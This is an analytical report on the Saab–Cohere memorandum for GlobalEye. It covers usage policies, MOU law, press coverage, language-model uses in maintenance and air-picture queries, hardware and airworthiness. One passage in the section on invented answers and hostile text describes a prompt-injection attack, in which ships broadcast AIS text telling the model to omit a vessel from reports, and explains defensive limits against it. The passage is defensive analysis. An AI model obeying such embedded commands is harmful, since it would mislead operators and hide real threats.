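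Those terms don't mention armed forces. Cohere's usage policy, last updated in November 2024, bars customers from using its products for activities "that relate to the production, sale, trafficking, or marketing of weapons". It also bars uses where a failure could reasonably be expected to cause death, injury or severe damage. Cohere exempts back-office work, such as document summaries and internal search assistants, from this second rule. An older set of terms, from September 2022, went further in one respect by prohibiting the use of the products to create or operate weaponry, according to Hemmadi. Cohere's separate policy for the open models from its research lab forbids promoting or engaging in violence and doesn't mention military use either.

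The weapons rule is hard to reconcile with some of Cohere's agreements. Hanwha wanted Cohere's help designing and manufacturing submarines, and a submarine armed with torpedoes is a weapon in any ordinary sense. Cohere may agree on different terms with individual customers, and it may define "weapons" more narrowly.

For GlobalEye, the rule on dangerous failures matters more. Software that searches a maintenance manual would probably count as back-office work, at least if a technician checks the answer, but software that advises an operator which unidentified aircraft to intercept would not, because a mistake might get someone killed.

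Cohere would also have trouble enforcing its policy on a military network. It reserves the right to suspend a customer's access if it learns of a violation. But Ferris told the senators that when a model runs on a government's own infrastructure, the developer should have no access to the customer's data. This isolation makes the product attractive to armed forces, but it also means Cohere would learn of misuse only if the customer or a whistleblower reported it.

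Critics have publicly objected to Cohere's American ties more than to its military work. Sobowale objected to both CoreWeave and Palantir, and argued that Ottawa was risking the control over data that it wanted to protect. She also noted that fourteen publishers were suing Cohere for training on their articles without permission and for generating fake articles under their names. Cohere called the suit frivolous, but an American court refused to dismiss it in November 2025. Cohere's staff have held no visible protest like the one at Palantir in 2018, when more than 200 employees signed a petition against Palantir's work for US immigration authorities.

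### Why Cohere wanted the business

By June 2025, Cohere reportedly had annualised revenue of US$100 million, more than double the figure at the start of the year. BetaKit, citing figures from The Information, reports that Cohere had told investors in 2023 to expect about US$450 million by then.

In August 2025 Cohere raised US$500 million at a valuation of US$6.8 billion, up from US$5.5 billion a year earlier. That was 68 times its reported annual revenue, which makes sense only if sales rise steeply for years. Governments buy slowly, but they sign large contracts and seldom change suppliers. Canada's 2025 budget included C$81.8 billion over five years for the armed forces, as BetaKit's *Cohere partners with German submarine maker* notes, and that didn't include the submarines.

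Cohere also faced pressure from much larger AI laboratories. Frosst told The Peak, a Canadian business newsletter, that others were burning cash in pursuit of artificial general intelligence, while Cohere made models efficient and secure enough for companies to use now. Cohere has since sought to grow as well. In September 2026 it signed an agreement to merge with the German developer Aleph Alpha, as Potter (2026) reports in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*.

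Cohere faced the same rivals in defence. By mid-2025 Anthropic had released models for American national security agencies, OpenAI was working with the drone maker Anduril, and Google and Meta had changed their policies to let the US military use their models. An on-premises product wasn't enough to set Cohere apart, but it was the only Canadian company among these competitors.

Cohere sells what it calls sovereign AI, which a country can run and control without depending on a foreign company or government. People disagree about how much control is enough. Gomez argued in Fortune (2026) that a country which rents its AI from abroad can lose access whenever the provider or its government chooses. Cohere and the French company Mistral are among the few developers of large models outside the United States and China. The Logic's *Cohere and Mistral see the upside* calls both companies surprise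 beneficiaries of American efforts to dominate AI.

Being Canadian also helped Cohere commercially under the industrial benefits policy, because a foreign arms company could get both useful software and credit with ISED from a contract with Cohere. Thales, which still had about C$21.3 million of obligations to meet, said it would use its contract this way. Such partners could also bring Cohere customers that it would struggle to reach alone. TKMS supplies submarines to more than a third of NATO's members, and Saab had GlobalEye customers in Europe and the Gulf.

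## The memorandum of 23 March 2026

Saab announced its agreement with Cohere in six short paragraphs, two of them quotations. Neither company appears to have published the memorandum, so the announcement is the main evidence of what they agreed.

### What Saab announced

According to Saab, the MOU "establishes a framework for collaboration" on AI "in support of GlobalEye". A framework normally sets general terms, and the partners then agree on each project separately. The phrase "in support of" is broad enough to cover software on the operators' consoles as well as software that mechanics use in a hangar or Saab's engineers use in Sweden.

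Saab describes the agreement as "directly connected to the GlobalEye opportunity in Canada", meaning a possible sale of the aircraft there, but doesn't describe a Canadian order as a condition. It adds that the agreement would also serve present and future operators elsewhere, and hopes to use the resulting technology and skills across its product range.

The companies are to explore areas "such as data-driven mission support, maintenance tools and information processing". Mission support could mean planning a patrol, helping the crew during it or writing the report afterwards. A maintenance tool could be a search engine for manuals or a program that predicts when a part will fail, and these need quite different data. Information processing could describe almost any software. Saab gives these areas only as examples, so the companies can add others or drop some.

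Saab gives one technical detail, an "on-premises integration into complex secure aerospace environments". Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told Fortune in June that customers can run its models on systems where Cohere has no remote access and cannot revoke the service. An air force with such a system could keep using the software during a dispute with Cohere. But Saab doesn't specify whose premises. If the models ran on Saab's computers, Canada would still depend on Saab for access to them.

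The companies had also "identified" initial pilot projects to assess "potential pathways for cooperation", but Saab didn't say that any had begun. It described the pilots as aligned with the current needs of "the program". This probably means Saab's GlobalEye programme, because Canada's official timetable still put the detailed definition of its own project years away.

The two executives quoted in the announcement stressed different benefits. Micael Johansson, Saab's chief executive, praised Canada's industrial and technology partners and said that working with companies like Cohere strengthens Saab's supply chain and makes it more competitive abroad. He mentioned neither AI nor GlobalEye. Ivan Zhang of Cohere, who didn't mention Canada, promised only to "explore" what AI might do for the people using it, including raising their "operational tempo", the pace at which a force can act.

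### What the companies left out

Saab gave no price and didn't say whether either company would pay the other. It gave no start or end dates for the pilot projects, and BetaKit noted that Saab didn't elaborate on what they were. Saab also didn't name the models, whose size would affect whether they could run on the aircraft.

The announcement also doesn't rule out similar work by Cohere with Boeing or L3Harris, Saab's rivals for the radar aircraft, and Cohere had already joined both bids for Canada's submarines. Saab didn't say that it would use only Cohere's models. The companies haven't disclosed who would own software they develop together, or whether Cohere could train its models on data from the aircraft.

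Saab also did not say what happens if Canada doesn't buy GlobalEye. The reference to other operators would allow the work to continue, but Saab would lose one of its main reasons for choosing Cohere, because the Emirates and France have no industrial policy that rewards it for hiring a Canadian AI company.

Some of these omissions are normal. Companies rarely publish the terms of an MOU, and details of how a military crew works or which parts of its aircraft fail could help an opponent. Saab also gave no start date or budget, though these would reveal much less.

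### The legal weight of an MOU

Calling a document an MOU doesn't settle whether it is legally binding. According to the University of Toronto's legal guidance on MOUs, that depends on whether the parties intended to be bound and whether their obligations are clear enough to enforce. A promise to pay a fixed sum every year may be enforceable, but a promise to cooperate toward a general goal is probably too vague.

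Ontario's Court of Appeal set out a fuller test in 1991, in a case involving the company Kernels Popcorn. Mann Lawyers' *Is an "Agreement to Agree" Enforceable?* (2019) quotes the decision at length. If parties have agreed on all the essential terms and intend to be bound, they have a contract, even if they plan to sign a formal document later. They don't have one if essential terms are still open, if the wording is too general, or if they didn't intend to be bound until they signed the formal document.

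An MOU can be legally binding. In *Mitsui & Co. (Point Aconi) Ltd. v. Jones Power Co. Ltd* (2000), senior executives had signed an MOU to settle disputes over a large construction contract, and one side then renounced it. The Nova Scotia Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that the MOU was binding, because it contained all the essential terms and didn't depend on further agreements. *Agreements to Agree* (Blaneys on Business, 2013) explains that courts may also enforce only part of such a document. For example, a confidentiality clause could bind two companies that have no duty to work together.

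Saab hasn't said which country's law governs its MOU with Cohere or whether the document is binding. Under the Ontario test, a promise to "explore" areas and assess "potential pathways" would almost certainly be too general to enforce. If so, either company could abandon the collaboration without penalty, although unpublished clauses on secrecy or intellectual property might still apply.

A teaming agreement is more specific because it concerns a particular bid. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Contractor Team Arrangements*, part of the US government's purchasing rules, describes one common form, in which a company bidding for a government contract agrees to use certain others as its subcontractors. Partners often also promise not to join a rival bid, and Toomey (2024), in *Government Contracts*, warns against vague or one-sided promises of this kind.

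Saab signed a teaming agreement with the simulator company CAE in May 2026 to pursue the Canadian radar aircraft programme, with CAE contributing training and simulation. The two companies already had a general cooperation agreement from November 2025. Saab doesn't appear to have announced a similar teaming agreement with Cohere.

Even a teaming agreement may not guarantee work. WRVB Law describes an American case in which two contractors, CGI and FCi, teamed up to bid for a visa processing contract. Their agreement covered CGI's part in preparing the bid and how the two would negotiate a subcontract if they won, but it gave CGI no enforceable right to that subcontract.

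Cohere's MOU with Saab is further from a contract than the term sheet Saab signed with Canada's Defence Investment Agency in September 2026, since Cohere and Saab haven't publicly defined a product. A term sheet sets out the scope and main terms of a deal that the parties are about to negotiate. This one covers six aircraft with training and support, but Saab's *Canada takes next step towards future GlobalEye capability* (2026) makes clear that Canada has not committed to buy them. Normally, only a contract would create that commitment and set a price, delivery dates and remedies if either side fails to perform.

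### The announcement and its coverage

Most of the coverage relied on Saab's text. Joint Forces News' *Saab and Cohere Sign AI Collaboration MoU* reproduces it. The Canadian Press, in a story carried by the Lethbridge Herald, wrote cautiously that the companies would "explore partnering" on the aircraft. BetaKit wrote that they planned to explore partnering to "embed" Cohere's AI into Saab's GlobalEye offering. This is a fair reading of "integration", especially since an offering can include equipment on the ground. But BetaKit also suggested in a photo caption that the jet "could soon leverage" the AI, although Saab had given no date.

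Hemmadi (2026), in *Cohere to work with Saab on AI for military aircraft*, wrote that the tools could help process information in flight. Airframer's *Saab and Cohere align AI capability with GlobalEye growth plans* (2026) describes the companies as adding AI to existing GlobalEye systems "rather than developing standalone tools". Chomsky, in *Saab and Cohere join forces on advanced AI for GlobalEye*, expected the pilot projects to inform further development.

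Army Recognition's *Saab and Cohere launch AI upgrade for GlobalEye early warning aircraft* adds the most. According to the headline, the AI will speed up threat detection. Jérôme Brahy writes, without citing a source, that the pilots will test AI in real mission conditions and that the AI can classify objects, highlight threats and forecast failures. He also writes that the agreement is meant to test and develop applications, not to put them into immediate use, which contradicts the headline's claim that the companies have launched an upgrade.

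Brahy expects AI to merge the data from several sensors into a single picture, but GlobalEye already has software that does this, the Track Data Fusion Engine, which he describes later in the article. "Faster threat detection" is doubtful because the radar and other sensors do the detecting. Cohere's language models would be more likely to save time afterwards, when people interpret and report what the sensors found.

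| Claim | Outlet | Basis in Saab's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| The companies will explore working together on GlobalEye | Lethbridge Herald | Stated |
| They will explore embedding AI in the GlobalEye offering | BetaKit | Close to Saab's "on-premises integration" |
| AI could help process information in flight | Hemmadi | Possible, but Saab doesn't mention use in flight |
| The work concerns existing systems, with no standalone tools | Airframer | None |
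| The pilots will inform further development | Chomsky | Implied |
| The pilots will take place in real mission conditions | Army Recognition | None |
| AI will classify objects and highlight threats | Army Recognition | None beyond "data-driven mission support" |
| AI will predict failures | Army Recognition | None beyond "maintenance tools" |
| The MOU is non-binding | Army Recognition | Not stated, but likely from the wording |

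### Since March

By early December 2026, neither company appeared to have announced the start, content or results of a pilot. Several later statements by Saab and Canada could naturally have mentioned Cohere. The highlights of Saab's first-quarter results, published a month after the MOU, don't mention the company. Saab (2026) issued those results with a notice that EU market rules required it to make them public. The Cohere announcement has no such notice, so Saab evidently didn't expect the MOU to move its share price. However, with quarterly sales of SEK 19.2 billion, Saab could have expected the same of a fairly large software contract.

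When Prime Minister Mark Carney announced on 27 May that Canada would negotiate with Saab, he didn't name Cohere either. He promised jobs "from the skilled trades to engineering and compute", which could include AI work. The Government of Canada's *Canada is strengthening defence, sovereignty, and industrial capacity through investments and partnerships* (2026) names Bombardier as an expected partner and refers to the rest only as "other Canadian companies". Saab's September announcement of the term sheet also doesn't mention Cohere, though it lists industrial participation among the subjects still under discussion.

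Saab has been more open about some of its other AI work. In November, Singsit (2026) reported in *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* that an AI agent developed by Saab had flown a Gripen E fighter in simulated long-range combat. Saab was willing to publicise that trial despite its military sensitivity, so secrecy alone may not explain why it has said so little about the Cohere pilot projects. Another reason may be that an AI-flown fighter makes better publicity than a tool for searching maintenance manuals.

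### A sales argument or a development project

Both companies could benefit from the MOU even if they never built anything. Saab gained a well-known Canadian AI partner during its private talks with the government. The University of Toronto's guidance says one reason to sign an MOU is to show commitment to a third party, and the Canadian government was an obvious third party. Any paid work that followed might also earn Saab credit under Canada's industrial benefits rules.

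Cohere gained its first publicly announced partner in military aviation and a possible way to reach GlobalEye operators abroad. Hemmadi calls Cohere a "go-to partner" for large defence companies seeking Canadian contracts. As far as is publicly known, Cohere gave up little in return.

If the companies went on to develop software, the gains could be larger. Saab would get language models without training its own, and Cohere would learn what an aircraft manufacturer and its customers need. Such work would take engineers' time, access to data and probably money, and neither company has announced that it has committed any of these.

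The timing and wording suggest that the MOU was mainly a sales argument. Saab announced it during the Canadian talks, linked it directly to the sale and ended the announcement by promising "high-value industrial cooperation in Canada". Saab has also used partnerships to promote its Gripen fighter. In July it signed an MOU with CAE on Gripen training, according to Singsit (2026), in *Saab, CAE agree to partner on Gripen fighter training in Canada*. In October it reached further agreements with Canadian aerospace firms, which Singsit (2026), in *Saab expands Canadian partnerships in bid for Gripen fighter contract*, describes as part of the same campaign.

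The technical plans may still have been genuine. Canada's rules encourage suppliers to tie real investments to a sale, so a genuine project might have been announced in much the same words. The best evidence that the plans were genuine is that the companies had already chosen pilot projects and linked them to the programme's current needs.

Cohere's other defence partnerships offer a rough comparison. TKMS signed a contract with Cohere about five and a half months after their MOU, and Hanwha agreed to a trial project about two months after its own. In October 2026 the Canadian navy ordered AI work from Thales, with Cohere as a partner, according to WebWire's *Thales and Cohere Reach New Milestone*. The public record shows no comparable step with Saab more than eight months after the MOU. But Saab had less reason to advertise one, because it had been Canada's preferred supplier since May,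 while TKMS and Hanwha were still competing when they took these steps.

On this evidence, the MOU did more for Saab's sales campaign than for the aircraft, at least in its first eight months. The pilot projects may be running in private, or the companies may be waiting for Canada to sign. A Canadian contract would require Saab to name specific industrial deals, giving it a practical reason to decide whether to proceed.

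## What language models could do for GlobalEye

Saab and Cohere have not published a design for the software they might build together. Saab has named only three broad areas: mission support, maintenance tools and information processing. Any account of how the software would work must therefore rely on Cohere's existing products and research into similar tools.

### Work that stays with the radar software

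A language model would not replace the software that turns radar echoes into tracks. Engineers can estimate in advance how often that software will miss an object or raise a false alarm. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. It does large amounts of arithmetic slowly and sometimes makes mistakes.

The track picture is also too large, and changes too fast, to feed to a language model as text. If the number, position, course, speed and identity of one track take up 50 tokens, 1,000 tracks take up 50,000. Cohere says its Command A+ model accepts 128,000 tokens at a time. It could take in at most two snapshots of the picture, and both would be out of date within seconds.

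Other kinds of AI can work closer to the sensors. For example, a neural network can learn to tell a fishing boat from a patrol vessel by its radar image. Cohere's products mostly handle text, speech and documents, although Command A+ also accepts images.

### From fault code to repair step

Aircraft technicians spend 20 to 40% of their time looking for information, according to earlier research cited in *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026). Work on one connector in the anti-skid brakes of an Airbus A320 required 62 sections of the manual and 11 other documents.

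A language model can't solve this from memory. The training data of Command A+ ends on 1 April 2025 and probably didn't include Saab's manuals. A whole manual is also too long to paste into the model. Even the Cessna 172, a four-seat propeller aircraft, has a 961-page manual. In the test by Ha and colleagues, each page took up about 780 tokens. At that rate, the full manual would have nearly six times as many tokens as Command A+ can process at once.

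Retrieval-augmented generation avoids both problems because the model first fetches the relevant documents and then answers from them. As an invented example, GlobalEye's self-test might report a fault code for low coolant flow to the radar.

Long before the fault occurs, software divides the manuals, parts lists and old fault reports into passages and labels each with its page, revision date and the aircraft it applies to. Cohere's *Release Notes* describe a model for the first step, called Parse, which converts complicated pages and tables into plain text. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Version 4 of Cohere's embedding model, Embed, produces 1,536 numbers for each passage by default.

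When the technician enters the code and describes the symptoms, the embedding model turns this question into a vector too. Search software compares it with every stored vector, usually by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Here q is the question's vector and p is a passage's. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if the question and passage have little in common. The software keeps perhaps the 50 highest-scoring passages. A second model, called a reranker, compares each one with the question more carefully and moves the most useful ones to the top.

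The language model receives the question with the top few passages and writes an answer. The answer might list two steps, checking the coolant level and then inspecting the pump's connector, with a page reference for each. The technician opens those pages, confirms that they apply to this aircraft, and follows the manual rather than the model's answer. The technician then records the repair in the maintenance log, where the system can find it the next time the fault occurs.

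Vector search can confuse fault codes, because two codes that differ by one digit can have almost the same vector but refer to different parts. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *CAMB*, tested models on aircraft maintenance tasks, such as matching a fault description to the right entry in a troubleshooting manual. They found that embedding models were better at recognising similar meanings than at retrieving the correct fact. A simple remedy is to have ordinary software look up the exact code in a table and use vector search only for the description of the symptoms. Language models also answered 60 to 70% of the study's multiple-choice maintenance questions correctly. Models have improved a good deal since mid-2025, but a technician would still want to check their answers against the manual.

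Ha and colleagues built a complete system for the Cessna manual. Its search model works with an image of each page, so it can find diagrams as well as text. They tested it on 400 questions that a language model wrote from the manual and maintenance experts checked. The correct page came first for 69% of the questions and was among the top five for 93%. For questions about diagrams, the correct page came first only 47% of the time. Because the questions came from the manual, they probably share more of its wording than a technician's questions would, which makes the search easier.

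OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then used the five pages the search had found to answer 100 of the questions. Its answers averaged 87% on a measure of how close they were in meaning to the correct answers. An answer that omits a safety step can still score highly on this measure, so the 87% isn't the share of answers that were correct. Ha and colleagues didn't measure how much time the system would save technicians.

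One of their examples shows how an error can spread. The question was how to remove a radio antenna. The search found a page with a diagram of the antenna but missed the page before it, which has the procedure, so the model invented a procedure from the diagram. The invented procedure left out the manual's first step, turning off the master switch. Its steps were plausible and it referred to a real diagram, so a hurried technician might have followed it.

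A follow-up paper, *Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG* (2026), adds suggestions for which tools to use. Manuals often leave the choice of ordinary hand tools to the technician's experience, and the wrong tool can damage the aircraft.

### Predicting failures

Predictive maintenance uses statistical models of sensor measurements, such as temperature, pressure and vibration, to forecast which part will fail next. A system that answers questions from manuals can't make these forecasts. Suppose the vibration of a cooling pump has risen from 2 to 3 millimetres a second over 200 flight hours, and the limit is 5. If the trend continues, the pump will reach the limit after another 400 hours, and the air force can replace it at a scheduled inspection before then. Real systems combine many measurements and estimate the probability of failure within a given period.

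These models need a record of past failures to learn from. Bombardier's jets have many owners, so there should be plenty of data on their engines and generators. But only the Emirates' five GlobalEyes have been in service for long, and some radar parts may never have failed on any of them.

A language model could extract the part, date and cause of each fault from technicians' notes, which would give the statistical model more consistent data. It could also explain a forecast in plain language. However, Cohere's products are much closer to searching manuals than to forecasting.

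### Questions about the air picture

To support a crew during a mission, the model would need current data, which it could get through tool use. Developers give the model a written description of each program it may call and the inputs that program accepts. To get information, the model writes a request in a fixed format. Ordinary software runs the request and returns the result, which the model uses to write its reply.

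Cohere Labs' *command-a-plus-05-2026-w4a4*, which describes a compressed version of Command A+, shows this with a sales database. When a user asks for a summary of sales on 29 September 2023, the model writes a request containing that date and receives the totals. If the developer has switched on citations, the model also marks each figure in its answer with the result that supports it.

An operator could query a track database in the same way, for example by asking which unidentified aircraft within 200 km of Iqaluit, in the Canadian Arctic, have turned south in the past ten minutes. The model would translate the question into search conditions, and a conventional program would measure the distances, compare the headings and return the matching tracks. Errors could still occur at any of these steps.

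| Step | Possible error | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The model interprets the question | It looks for aircraft that are flying south, not ones that have just turned | Show the operator the search conditions in plain words |
| The model writes the request | It confuses kilometres with nautical miles, or local time with universal time | Fix the units in the software and reject unlikely values |
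| The database returns the tracks | A track has the wrong identity, or the radar has lost the aircraft and the position is only a prediction | Show when the radar last detected each aircraft |
| The model writes the answer | It leaves out a track or mixes up two of them | Highlight the matching tracks on the map, straight from the database |
| The operator uses the answer | The operator accepts it without looking at the tracks | Require the operator to open a track before acting on it |

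Developers could also let the model write its own database queries, a technique called text-to-SQL. *LLM-Driven Data Generation and a Novel Soft Metric for Evaluating Text-to-SQL* (2025) proposes a way to score such queries in aviation maintenance. Text-to-SQL lets users ask questions that the developers didn't anticipate, but a flawed query may run without an error message and return the wrong tracks. For a crew in flight, a few fixed, well-tested searches would probably be safer.

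Cohere's models have become much better at using tools. *Introducing Command A+* (2026) reports that the model scored 85% on τ²-Bench Telecom, a set of simulated customer-support problems, compared with 37% for the earlier Command A Reasoning. On Terminal-Bench Hard, which tests difficult work at a computer's command line, the score rose from 3% to 25%. Neither test resembles a surveillance mission, but both show that the model still fails at some jobs with several steps. Errors also accumulate, so a model that gets each step of a five-step task right 98% of the time completes the whole task correctly only about 90% of the time.

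Information processing could also mean help with paperwork. After a patrol of ten hours or more, the crew has to report what it saw and did. Cohere's speech model, Transcribe, could turn recorded radio calls into text, and a Command model could draft a report from this text and the mission log. The version of Transcribe that Cohere released in March 2026 covers 14 languages, including English, French and Arabic but not Swedish. Static, engine noise and call signs would make radio traffic harder to transcribe than an office meeting. To limit errors, conventional software could copy times and positions from the log, and the model would write only the sentences around them. Each statement could link to its log entry so that an officer can check the report before signing it.

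### An illustration: fitting a model on board

Whether a model could run on the aircraft depends first on its size. A model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers set during training, and the computer has to hold all of them in fast memory. With the parameters in billions, the memory they need in gigabytes (GB) is:

memory = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. Developers often store each parameter in fewer bits, which saves memory but rounds the numbers more coarsely.

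Command A, Cohere's flagship in March 2025, has 111 billion parameters. It needs 111 GB of memory at 8 bits per parameter and about 56 GB at 4 bits. Cohere released its successor, Command A+, in May 2026, and that model still appeared to be the flagship in early December. The table compares both with two smaller Cohere models, one for writing software and one for reading documents.

| Model | Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
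|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A (March 2025) | 111 billion | 222 GB | 111 GB | 56 GB |
| Command A+ (May 2026) | 218 billion | 436 GB | 218 GB | 109 GB |
| North Mini Code (June 2026) | 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
| Parse (August 2026) | 2.3 billion | 4.6 GB | 2.3 GB | 1.2 GB |

These are minimum figures. In the 4-bit version of Command A+, Cohere Labs compressed only part of the model and left the rest at full precision, so the file is larger than 109 GB. The computer also needs working memory for each conversation, so five operators using the model at once would need more memory than one operator would.

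Command A+ is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its parameters belong to 128 groups called experts, and for each token the model uses eight of these plus one that it always uses. Only 25 billion parameters are active at a time, less than a quarter as many as in Command A, which uses all of its parameters for every token. This makes the newer model faster but doesn't save memory, because the model may use different experts for the next token.

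Cohere Labs says the 4-bit version needs at least two Nvidia H100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, and the 16-bit version needs at least eight. Command A also needed two, so Cohere has nearly doubled the size of its flagship model without raising the minimum number of GPUs.

Two GPUs are easy to install in a ground station, since they fit in one server and a technician can replace a failed part the same day. They are harder to run on a business jet. The most powerful version of the H100 draws up to 700 watts, and with processors and fans the server might draw 2 to 3 kilowatts. Nearly all of that turns into heat, which the aircraft would have to remove. The server would also have to withstand vibration and a loss of cabin pressure. Saab doesn't appear to have published how much power and cooling GlobalEye has to spare, so it isn't clear whether the aircraft could support two GPUs.

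A smaller model would make this easier. The Decoder's *Cohere open sources its strongest model yet* reports that Command A+ scored just under 37 points on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, about the same as Google's Gemma 4 31B. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 31 billion parameters needs only about 16 GB of memory. Saab could use such a model within Cohere's own software. Cohere's *North 2* explains that this version of the company's agentic platform, released in October 2026, also accepts models from other companies. However, relying on an American model would weaken the case for choosing a Canadian partner.

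Saab could also divide the work between two models. A small one on the aircraft could answer simple questions and transcribe speech, and a large one on the ground could handle maintenance, planning and reports. GlobalEye can already send its data to a ground station, so the large model could help during a flight as long as the link held.

### An illustration: one threat in 1,000 tracks

A tool that warns the crew of threats has to overcome a statistical problem. Suppose it reviews 1,000 tracks, one of which is a real threat. It flags a real threat 95% of the time and a harmless track 2% of the time. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any warning system, with or without a language model.

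On average, the tool will produce 0.95 correct alerts and 999 × 0.02 = 19.98 false ones, so fewer than 5% of its roughly 21 alerts will be real. An operator who checks about 20 harmless aircraft for each real threat may soon stop taking the alerts seriously.

Even if the tool caught every threat, the share of alerts that are real threats would rise only from 4.5% to 4.8%. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 1,000 harmless tracks.

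Repeated checks could produce more false alerts. If the tool reviewed the picture once a minute and made new mistakes each time, the crew would receive about 1,200 false alerts an hour, or 240 for each of the five operators. In practice, the tool would probably flag many of the same tracks again, and software could suppress these repeats.

A better solution is to remove harmless tracks before the tool reviews them. Suppose ordinary software clears 950 aircraft because they answer an IFF query or match a filed flight plan. The 49 harmless tracks that remain produce about one false alert, so roughly half of all alerts are real. But the software might also clear a hostile aircraft posing as an airliner.

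### Invented answers and hostile text

Citations help with invented answers, but a reference can point to a real page that doesn't support the claim, as in the antenna example. Developers can add an independent check. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (2026) describes a maintenance system in which fixed rules compare the model's conclusions with the evidence and suppress any without support. The software can also decline to answer when the search finds nothing relevant. Both methods reduce wrong answers but also withhold some correct ones.

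Another approach is to show technicians how uncertain the system is. *Evidence-Grounded Decision Support for Aircraft Line Maintenance* (2026), which used defect reports from the US Federal Aviation Administration, combines retrieval with conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives a set of possible answers instead of one. Developers choose how often the set must contain the correct answer, say 90% of the time, and use past cases to calculate how large it has to be. A technician can start with the likely cause if the set contains only one, but will know from a set of eight that the system can't narrow down the fault. The 90% figure holds only if new cases resemble the old ones, which is hard to ensure for a rare aircraft.

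Opponents could also try to manipulate the model by hiding commands in the text it processes, an attack called prompt injection. This can work because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text and may follow a command in the data. GlobalEye collects some of this text directly from ships, which broadcast their names and destinations over AIS and can send short safety messages. A hostile crew could transmit an instruction to leave a certain vessel out of every report. Intercepted messages and supplier documents could carry similar commands.

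Training makes a model less likely to obey such text but doesn't guarantee that it won't, so engineers also try to limit the harm the model can do if it obeys. They can let it read tracks but not change or delete them, require an operator's approval before it sends messages, and keep free text from outside sources away from any model with access to sensitive tools. Displaying tracks directly from the database would also let the operator see a vessel the model had left out.

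In October 2026 Cohere announced plans to buy AISLE, a company whose software finds and repairs unknown security flaws in other software. AISLE's software could help protect the programs around a model. Prompt injection is a different problem because it exploits how the model itself works.

### Delay, secrecy and updates

The Cessna system took about 17 seconds to answer a question, including 12 seconds to search for pages on an ordinary processor. A technician can wait that long, but an aircraft flying at 900 km/h covers more than 4 km in that time. GPUs would shorten the search, but the model could still take several seconds to answer, especially if it writes out its reasoning first, as Command A+ can. The usual solution is to avoid using the language model for urgent tasks. Radar warnings would go straight to the screen, and a search would show matching tracks immediately, then add the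 written explanation.

On-premises software keeps an air force's secrets from Cohere, and according to Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview*, the customer can also isolate the model from all networks. But isolation does not keep secrets from the system's own users, who often have different security clearances. If the system indexes documents at every level, it could reveal top-secret information to someone with a lower clearance. The software therefore has to check each user's permissions before the search, so that the model never receives a passage the user is not allowed to read. Training the model further on secret documents is riskier, because there is no reliable way to make it share what it has learned with some users while withholding it from others. An air force that shares its aircraft's data with allies would need the same controls for each country.

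Isolation also complicates updates. Cohere's *Deploying Models in Private Environments* explains that customers download the packaged software with a licence key and can then copy it into an air-gapped network. For an aircraft, this would probably mean loading it on the ground, because sending 109 GB over a 10-megabit satellite link would take about 24 hours. The air force could update its manuals and other documents more often than the model, since they are much smaller and the model doesn't need retraining to use them. Before installing a new model, it could compare the old and new models' answers to a fixed set of test questions. It could also keep the old model in case the new one has problems.

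Cohere published Command A+ under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and share the model. Saab or an air force could keep running a copy without Cohere's permission. They would still need someone to maintain the surrounding software. Cohere's *Private Deployment* indicates that the company also specifies hardware for each customer.

### Airworthiness

Aviation authorities approve safety-related software by examining how its developers designed and tested it. The main civil standard, DO-178C, which many military programmes also use, sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have. Level A covers software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, and level E covers software whose failure would not affect safety. At level A, developers must trace the code to written requirements and show that their tests have exercised every decision in it.

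A language model doesn't fit this process. Its behaviour depends on billions of parameters that nobody wrote to meet a particular requirement. It can also give different answers to the same question, because it normally chooses among likely tokens partly at random. Developers can switch off the random choice, which makes the answers much more repeatable. But a small change in a question's wording can still change the answer, and nobody can test every question a crew might ask.

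The practical approach is to use the model only where its failure can't endanger the aircraft. Engineers could put it on a separate computer that receives data from the mission system but can't send commands to the flight controls or the radar. If the model failed, the crew could switch it off and continue the mission. Conventional, certified software would handle anything the aircraft's safety depends on. With this separation, the model might qualify for level E.

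Airworthiness rules would not cover every danger. A wrong answer from the model could lead an operator to send a fighter after the wrong aircraft without endangering GlobalEye itself, so the air force would have to test the model's advice separately. In maintenance, a wrong answer could make the aircraft unsafe even if the model runs only on a computer in the hangar. Technicians must work from the approved manual, so they could use the model to find the right page but would still have to follow the manual itself.

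Even at level E, the computer would need approval as equipment. National Defence's airworthiness authority would want evidence that the aircraft can carry, power and cool the computer, and that it won't catch fire or interfere with the radios or navigation.

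## What comparable military projects have shown

Saab and Cohere haven't published any test of a language model with GlobalEye, so the nearest evidence comes from other military projects, one of which involves Cohere.

### Cohere and the Canadian navy

In October 2026 Thales Canada received a task order to bring agentic AI into the upkeep of Royal Canadian Navy ships, with Cohere as its partner. The order adds this work to an existing contract under which Thales repairs and maintains the navy's Arctic and offshore patrol ships and its supply ships, and trains their crews. Defense Daily put the contract's value at $631 million for the first eight years, with options that could extend it to 35 years and $4.1 billion.

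Thales's announcement on WebWire describes software that will automate selected support functions, coordinate workflows and help with routine activities. It doesn't list the functions. For example, a sailor might report a worn pump seal, and the software could then find the part number, check the stock, draft an order and propose a repair date.

Thales promises "human oversight", and Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang says navy personnel will remain "firmly in control". Neither explains whether a person must approve each step or only reviews the work afterwards. If the review comes afterwards, an agent's mistake may already have led to a wasted order for a spare part. If an agent could mark an inspection as complete, a ship might sail with a defect before anyone caught the mistake.

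The companies' aims have become more modest. When Thales announced the partnership in December 2025, Zhang described systems that would analyse complex naval environments in real time and deliver "actionable intelligence at operational speed". The October order is for administration, maintenance and logistics. Thales now mentions predictive maintenance and operational planning only as possible later uses of agentic AI.

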